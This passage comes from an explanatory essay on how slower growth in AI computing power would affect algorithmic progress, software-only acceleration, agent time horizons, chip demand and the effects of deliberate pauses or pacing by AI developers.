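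Barnett concludes that caps on computing power are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own, and that export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries. However, among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than hardware prices fell. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

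The catalog leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. It also covers only methods for the main stage of training, and none from the closed models of the leading American companies. These omissions understate the compute behind each discovery. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economize, so some could have made their discoveries with less compute.

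Counting innovations also gives them all equal weight. The transformer needed only eight GPUs of its day, well within both caps, but most of its advantage over older networks appears only in large training runs. Under strict caps, researchers could still have invented it but would have gained far less from it. Barnett's catalog is therefore good evidence that researchers can make discoveries with little compute, but it only weakly supports the idea that progress could continue without growth in compute.

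### Ways around a shortage of compute

Forethought argues that estimates of ρ from manufacturing exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research. Economists usually measure how output changes within a year or so, and estimates over longer periods tend to find easier substitution, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around their more plentiful input. The ratio of labor to capital in the data often varies only about twofold, whereas forecasts of AI research apply the formula to changes of a thousandfold or more. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

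Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments on such models. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that the number of these would not increase. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen for a decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

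That answer is weaker than it looks, because much of the progress over that decade came from improvements that helped more as training runs grew. A shortage of large experiments could have slowed the discovery of new methods while larger training runs kept the overall rate of progress up.

Davidson's most likely range for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply a maximum speed he finds implausible. He thinks six times today's speed is far too low a limit for trillions of superhuman researchers. This argument relies on intuition about what such researchers could do, and he accepts that a skeptic could believe in the low limit. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* traces the disagreement between the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Erdil and his frequent co-author Tamay Besiroglu to a quantity that nobody can yet measure.

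### Acceleration without more hardware

If research effort can replace compute well enough, AI research might speed up even on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems that did all the research would find more efficient algorithms, which would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would find further improvements. Forecasters call this a software-only acceleration or, in its extreme form, a software intelligence explosion. Without this acceleration, AI labor would only delay the effects of a hardware slowdown.

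Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the efficiency gains, and progress slows.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Here λ measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averages from three areas of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the ratio r = λ/β is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes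 ten times as fast after about 17 months. With λ at 0.6 and β at 1, each doubling would instead take about a third longer than the last.

The example assumes that compute never becomes a bottleneck. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), the source of those averages, calculates the effect of such a bottleneck. If compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and stays constant, doubling the labor multiplies effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase. That cuts the returns to about a third, so the paper's central estimates of r would fall from about 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

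Chan and colleagues add that the estimates come from years when compute grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to research labor may have come from larger training runs. With constant compute, r would be lower than the historical data suggest. But r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements in the later stages of training and a few brilliant AI researchers may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

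Whitfill and Wu conclude from the substitution formula that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, the loop accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one easier. If discoveries did that, a constant number of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress, which they consider implausible. Their model holds the number of experiments fixed, so it does not apply if better algorithms let labs learn as much from experiments that use less compute.

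Training time is another obstacle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that each new generation of AI could take months to train, though it expects workarounds.

Erdil and Davidson are closer in their forecasts than in their arguments. In 2025 Erdil estimated a 10 percent chance, roughly, that within the next decade algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while compute no more than doubled. Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. Davidson's event is more extreme, so their forecasts differ somewhat more than a comparison of the percentages would show.

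One of Erdil's reasons was that he expected AI research to be about as hard to automate as other remote work, and this reason has since weakened. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Erdil's argument about experiments, however, does not depend on how much of the labor AI can do.

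### Efficiency and capability

Cunningham and colleagues published a test of the feedback loop in September 2026, using data from a period when people still did much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. Because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, the researchers estimate returns to research of about 1. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15 percent.

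Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' output. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. That is below the threshold, even though the estimate is probably too high because it rests on the engineers' own impressions. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and their calculation does not cover later models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

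AI progress could speed up for a while and then stall, because the parts of training that AI agents cannot improve limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. If those parts use half of the compute, the agents can at most halve the total. The limit is even clearer for GPU programs, since one that already reaches half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Agents that remove efficiency slack can therefore produce a burst of progress that looks like the start of a lasting acceleration.

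Most earlier models treat software progress as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) divides it into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can already do. An acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, because more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

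Under Tadepalli's formula, with his value of 0.61 for σ between tasks, if AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labor would make research only 5.9 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 percent, the limit would be more than 360 times. But if a lab's chips can do only ten times as much work as its human staff, research can be at most 11 times as fast, however capable the AI is, until each chip does more work.

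Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete. Combining these with the length of typical research tasks, he calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. He estimated efficiency mainly from the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test.

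| | Returns to research | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Capability seems to be improving fast enough for an acceleration, while efficiency is improving at almost exactly the minimum rate needed. In 37 percent of the simulations, slow efficiency gains alone prevented an acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress was also the largest source of uncertainty, because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

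Some of that measured progress probably came from removing slack, which cannot continue indefinitely. If a tenth of it did, the efficiency estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.96, just below the threshold. Tadepalli's model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training. The 49 percent is therefore not a forecast, and including that additional compute would lower it.

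AI systems that do research use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so unlike human researchers, they use up some of the compute their work saves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Efficiency and the demand for chips

After DeepSeek released V3 and its reasoning model R1, many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when technology lets them use it more efficiently.

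Epoch AI agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. More efficient technology usually reduces total energy use, as when more economical cars save fuel, but more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. Whether efficiency raises or lowers the total use of AI depends on whether cheaper AI can replace other things that people pay for, especially labor.

The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers first rose, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of national output in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash. Most people who wanted a computer already had one, and a second added little. Epoch AI expects AI to be different if it learns to do a wide range of jobs. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national output and computing hardware only about 0.6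 percent, so spending on compute could grow roughly a hundredfold relative to the economy before it matched wages.

Better algorithms can also make large training runs more attractive. DeepSeek's main methods should work at larger scales than V3, so a company with more chips can use them to train a stronger model than it could before. Distillation, by contrast, mostly lets more developers reach an existing level of ability. Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, so better algorithms don't always reduce spending. This doesn't prove that better algorithms caused the increase, since investors were also responding to what the models could do.

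In a hardware slowdown, companies could not respond to higher demand by buying many more chips, so prices would change instead. Suppose a new method doubles the work each chip can do while the number of chips stays the same. If a 1 percent price cut raises customers' use by 2 percent, the price of AI services has to fall by only 29 percent to sell the extra work, and revenue per chip rises by 41 percent. If the same price cut raises use by only 0.5 percent, the price has to fall by 75 percent, and revenue per chip halves.

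When demand for computing is strong, each efficiency gain makes chips more valuable and increases the reward for the next one, so engineers would keep working on efficiency during a shortage even after large gains. If demand is weak, the first large gains would relieve the shortage, and engineers would then work less on efficiency.

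## Forecasts of AI progress if computing power grows more slowly

Most forecasts of AI progress extend recent trends, in which compute, algorithms and capabilities have all advanced at fairly steady rates. Compute cannot keep up its pace indefinitely, because each year's growth takes more money, electricity and factory capacity than the last. A forecaster who expects a slowdown has to estimate when it will come and whether algorithmic progress will slow with it.

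### How long compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation at the end of that year. If two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share reaches 20 × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84 percent after five years. After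 that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI chips and data centers every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, so three more doublings would take it to about 8 percent.

Money has not run short yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that these investments were on track to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends more on borrowing.

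Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. For $30 billion of that debt, the chip company Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the $30 billion and 8.5 percent on a riskier portion of the debt without the promise. The case suggests that money will not be the first limit on computing growth, although Anthropic's revenue then grew fivefold in five months, and lenders might be more cautious with a slower-growing company.

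Construction time may be a tighter limit. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors also prefer to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next, so longer waits delay later expansions too. If the 2025 trend continued, a lab would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With the longer waits, Edelman and Ho expect this around 2035.

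They concede that builders can sometimes go much faster. xAI finished its first large data center in 122 days. Company spending has not slowed since their September 2025 forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Chip production and power also allow some more growth. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chipmakers could support a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would reach the central estimate in about 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts if past trends continued. That is nearly three times the combined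 capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025.

Growth from longer training runs will probably end sooner. Developers have lengthened their runs about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers use more chips to make up the difference.

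Customer demand may cause a shortage before any of these limits slows the growth of supply. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) models how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran a large open model. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests. Demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, but it was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

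The ratio of demand to supply therefore grows by a factor of about 2.9 each year. With the lowest estimate of demand and the highest of supply, demand catches up in about four years. With the highest estimate of demand and the lowest of supply, it is already far ahead. The calculation leaves out chips other than Blackwell, which made up about 60 percent of the world's compute, and the improving efficiency of the models. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which is more direct evidence of a shortage.

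Emberson and Sevilla expect a shortage to push up the price of the largest models and lead companies to work harder on serving them efficiently. The shortage could also slow research if companies move chips from experiments to paying customers.

### A slowdown forecast in 2022

Forecasters have predicted the end of compute growth before. In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended a trend that OpenAI had identified in 2018. The compute used for the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this continued, training one model at Google's cloud prices would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. That date moved only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every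 two years.

One forecast was that the growth trend in computing power used to train the largest AI models would break within two or three years, and that it might have broken already. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), whereas the trend predicted 20,000.

Lohn and Musser were right that training compute would fall below its old trend. It grew roughly 1,600-fold in the five or so years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, whereas the old trend would have multiplied it more than 200,000-fold. But it still grew more than fourfold a year, and companies paid for that growth with budgets that seemed unlikely in 2022. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as the search for the Higgs boson had cost, about $13 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although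 that covered all its research and customers as well as training.

Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend more on algorithms and specialized applications, and they advised governments to invest in researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on compute. Algorithms did improve, but the leading companies also kept scaling up. The arithmetic showed that compute could not keep growing at the old rate, but it did not show how fast compute would grow instead, and forecasting capabilities requires knowing that.

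### From compute growth to time horizons

In November 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker forecast how slower compute growth would affect the time horizons of AI agents in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. A time horizon is the length of task that agents complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

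Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute for training, E the compute for experiments and A the quality of the algorithms. The first assumption is that Y depends only on effective compute, A × C. If a given multiple of effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same multiple, then

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A).

Each g is a growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, and γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that γ is constant from the steady growth of both compute and horizons over the period.

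The second assumption is a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures the effect of extra experiments rather than extra labor, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is steady only when the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so λg_E = βg_A, or g_A = (λ/β)g_E.

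The third assumption is that labs divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so that both grow at the same rate g. Substituting into the first equation gives

g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g.

The growth rate of the time horizon is a constant times g, the growth rate of compute, so halving g halves the horizon's growth rate. These rates are logarithms, so half of fourfold yearly growth is twofold growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which makes the constant 0.89. The horizon then doubles every seven months if compute grows 3.8-fold a year, and every 14 months if compute grows 1.95-fold.

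Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained the models in its family with nearly the same methods, so compute should account for most of the differences between them. The researchers measured some horizons directly on METR's tasks and inferred others from benchmark scores. Across four orders of magnitude of compute, the points lay close to straight lines on a logarithmic chart, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups.

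The largest models fell somewhat below the lines. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. After a correction for this, the single slope explained 95 percent of the variation.

The test used only 30 data points, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker do not consider it decisive. It also checks only the link between effective compute and horizons. Because algorithms hardly differ within a family, the test cannot show whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in experiment compute slows. Nearly half of the predicted slowdown comes from that effect.

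### One-month tasks in 2033

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would then continue at the rate planned for 2029 to 2030. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI agents complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80 percent reliability on such tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

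The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If horizons start growing at a quarter of their old rate, a milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began takes four years, a delay of three years. One that was two years away takes eight, a delay of six.

Delays also grow if extra compute helps less at larger scales, and there are hints of this in the results for the largest models. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, AI becomes able to complete one-week tasks with 50 percent reliability seven years late instead of two. OpenAI made the spending plans in 2025, and newer plans could make the slowdown start earlier or later.

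The basic model treats experiment compute as the only input to research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also tried a version that includes human researchers, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI agents could have a larger effect than human staff. If research labor, including agents, grew tenfold a year, the same formula with 3.8-fold compute growth would give a cut of only about 27 percent. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 1, and the extra labor would help less if the elasticity were lower.

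Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume there will be no software-only acceleration, so their forecast would stop applying if one began. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate, or, if AI speeds up AI research, accelerate dramatically. A compute slowdown would make slower progress more likely but would not rule out dramatic acceleration.

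The model also leaves out efficiency slack. In it, algorithms improve only through experiments, so a lab that runs short of chips cannot turn to known methods it had neglected. If real labs have such methods to adopt, progress would at first slow less than the model predicts. But if part of the algorithmic progress measured between 2019 and 2025 came from removing slack, progress would eventually slow more than the model predicts.

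### A worked slowdown

Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, so its effective compute grows 12-fold. Suppose compute growth then falls to 1.5-fold a year, which is roughly what a lab could expect a few years after its spending stopped rising. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, puts the recent improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would grow somewhat faster than that over the first few years, because a lab that owns its chips keeps the old ones while it buys new ones. If its stock has been quadrupling every year and its spending then stays constant, the stock grows 2.05-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, assuming no chips wear out.

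If compute grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in the time horizon model, algorithms improve 1.38-fold a year (1.5 to the power ln 3 / ln 4) and effective compute grows about 2.1-fold.

The proportional slowdown would happen gradually. In the equation for research, progress depends on the amount of experiment compute, and a lab keeps the compute it already has. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore this transition because it takes only months when compute grows quickly, but it takes longer when growth is slow. With β = 1, algorithms improve 2.3-fold in the first year after compute growth slows, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and the yearly improvement keeps falling towards 1.38-fold.

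| | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms slow gradually | Algorithms slow at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute in the first year | 4.5× | 3.4× | 2.1× |
| Growth over five years | 1,850× | 110× | 38× |
| Years of progress at the old pace | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| The same, with a one-time tenfold saving | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| How long the saving can hide the slowdown | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

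The last row is calculated from the difference between the old and new growth rates. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the lab falls behind its old trend by a factor of 12/4.5, or 2.7, each year. A tenfold saving makes up for this for ln 10 / ln 2.7, or about 2.3 years. If algorithmic progress slows immediately, the lab falls behind by a factor of 5.8 each year, and the saving makes up for it for 1.3 years.

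Tenfold is a generous estimate of what a leading lab could save today. DeepSeek's tenfold advantage over Meta came largely from a design that many developers have since adopted, and xAI could have gained a factor of about 3.6 by making better use of its chips. A tenfold saving would cover the gap for 1.3 years if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and for about nine months if their improvement slowed immediately.

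Forecasts therefore depend more on the link between compute and algorithms than on the size of the slack. Over five years, the first and last columns differ by a factor of almost 50, far more than the tenfold saving.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, considers a harsher case, in which the physical resources that a developer uses each year stop growing altogether. If efficiency doubles b times a year, the total compute accumulated after t years, relative to the starting level, is

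1 + (2^(bt) − 1) / (b ln 2).

If efficiency doubles every year, this comes to about 46 after five years, compared with 6 if efficiency doesn't improve. Lu counts improvements in chips, number formats, model design and software together, and concludes that one-time gains are not enough to sustain scaling.

The formula adds up compute over the whole period, but a developer would rarely spend five years on one training run. With runs of no more than about nine months, the largest run after five years is 32 (2⁵) times the size of the first if efficiency doubles every year, and the same size if efficiency does not improve. Repeated efficiency gains therefore matter even more than Lu's totals suggest.

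### Delays in the AI Futures model

A company can also slow down on purpose. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30 he published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run (the main stage of training) by six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

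The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with its own forecasting model, which allows AI to automate AI research. Lifland (2026) reports the median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. These results are for waiting periods that begin in January 2027 or apply throughout the period of rapid automation.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
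|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The difference arises largely because a waiting period postpones the use of each new model in research, slowing the feedback loop again with every generation, while the pretraining delay happens once, as other research continues and chips keep arriving. At 12-fold yearly growth, effective compute rises by a third in six weeks, so the postponed run can produce a better model than the original would have. The company mainly loses the use of the earlier model in the meantime. The time horizon model would also give almost no lasting delay, because compute still grows at the same rate.

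These estimates are medians of very wide distributions. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown, so a low estimate for Anthropic's delay supports its case. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. But Lifland calls even the 14-day period "non-negligible". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, called the 14 days inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

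### Whether a pause stores up progress

Opponents of longer pauses often argue that chips and ideas would accumulate while nobody trained large models, and that capabilities would jump when training resumed. This effect is often called an overhang. If it were large, a pause would delay progress only slightly and make the eventual advance more sudden.

How much accumulates depends on which activities stop. The research equation with β = 1 gives a rough estimate for a one-year pause, assuming again that compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold.

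| What stops for a year | Delay when the pause ends | Delay two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | None | None |
| Large training runs and experiments | 5 months | 11 days |
| Large training runs, experiments and growth in chips | 12 months | 12 months |

In the first case, labs have all the chips and algorithms they would have had anyway and need only the time to train a model. In the second, algorithms are a factor of three behind when the pause ends, but labs then have so many more chips than before that a year or two of new experiments far exceeds what they missed. Only the last case causes a lasting delay, because every later year starts with a smaller stock of chips.

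The second row depends on a lab being able to make up for lost experiments by running more of them at once. But some research has to happen in order, because people design an experiment after seeing the result of the previous one. Labs also couldn't discover improvements that appear only at large scale while large runs were forbidden. The real delay would be longer than 11 days, though how much longer can't be calculated from the equation.

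The first two rows also assume that labs keep buying chips at the old rate. That is reasonable for a pause of a few weeks. But in a pause of several years, developers would have no new models to sell, and Edelman and Ho's account suggests that lenders would wait for evidence of returns before financing the next expansion. Fewer chips would accumulate, and the outcome would be closer to the last row.

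Unused chips accumulate during a pause in training large models, but only some kinds of slack do. If small experiments continue, researchers will publish methods that no large model uses yet, and these add to slack until training resumes. A pause does not add to existing waste, such as idle GPUs or slow code. Engineers who were preparing a large run might spend the pause removing this waste. Labs would then get the efficiency gains earlier, but the gains would be no larger.

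The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the compute that companies use for AI research, which would slow the accumulation of ideas as well. A cap would also push labs to use their remaining chips better. If a cap cut a lab's research compute tenfold and the lab then removed 3.6-fold slack, it could do as much research as if its compute had been cut only 2.8-fold. After that, the lab would need new ideas and would have fewer experiments to test them with.

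Supporters of a pause can accept that capabilities would partly catch up afterward, because the pause is meant to give people time to learn how to make AI safe. A sudden jump would reduce that benefit, since researchers would have less time to study models of intermediate ability. Governments could soften the jump by raising computing limits gradually. They would also need to agree on the limits, because a country that paused alone would let others catch up. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.
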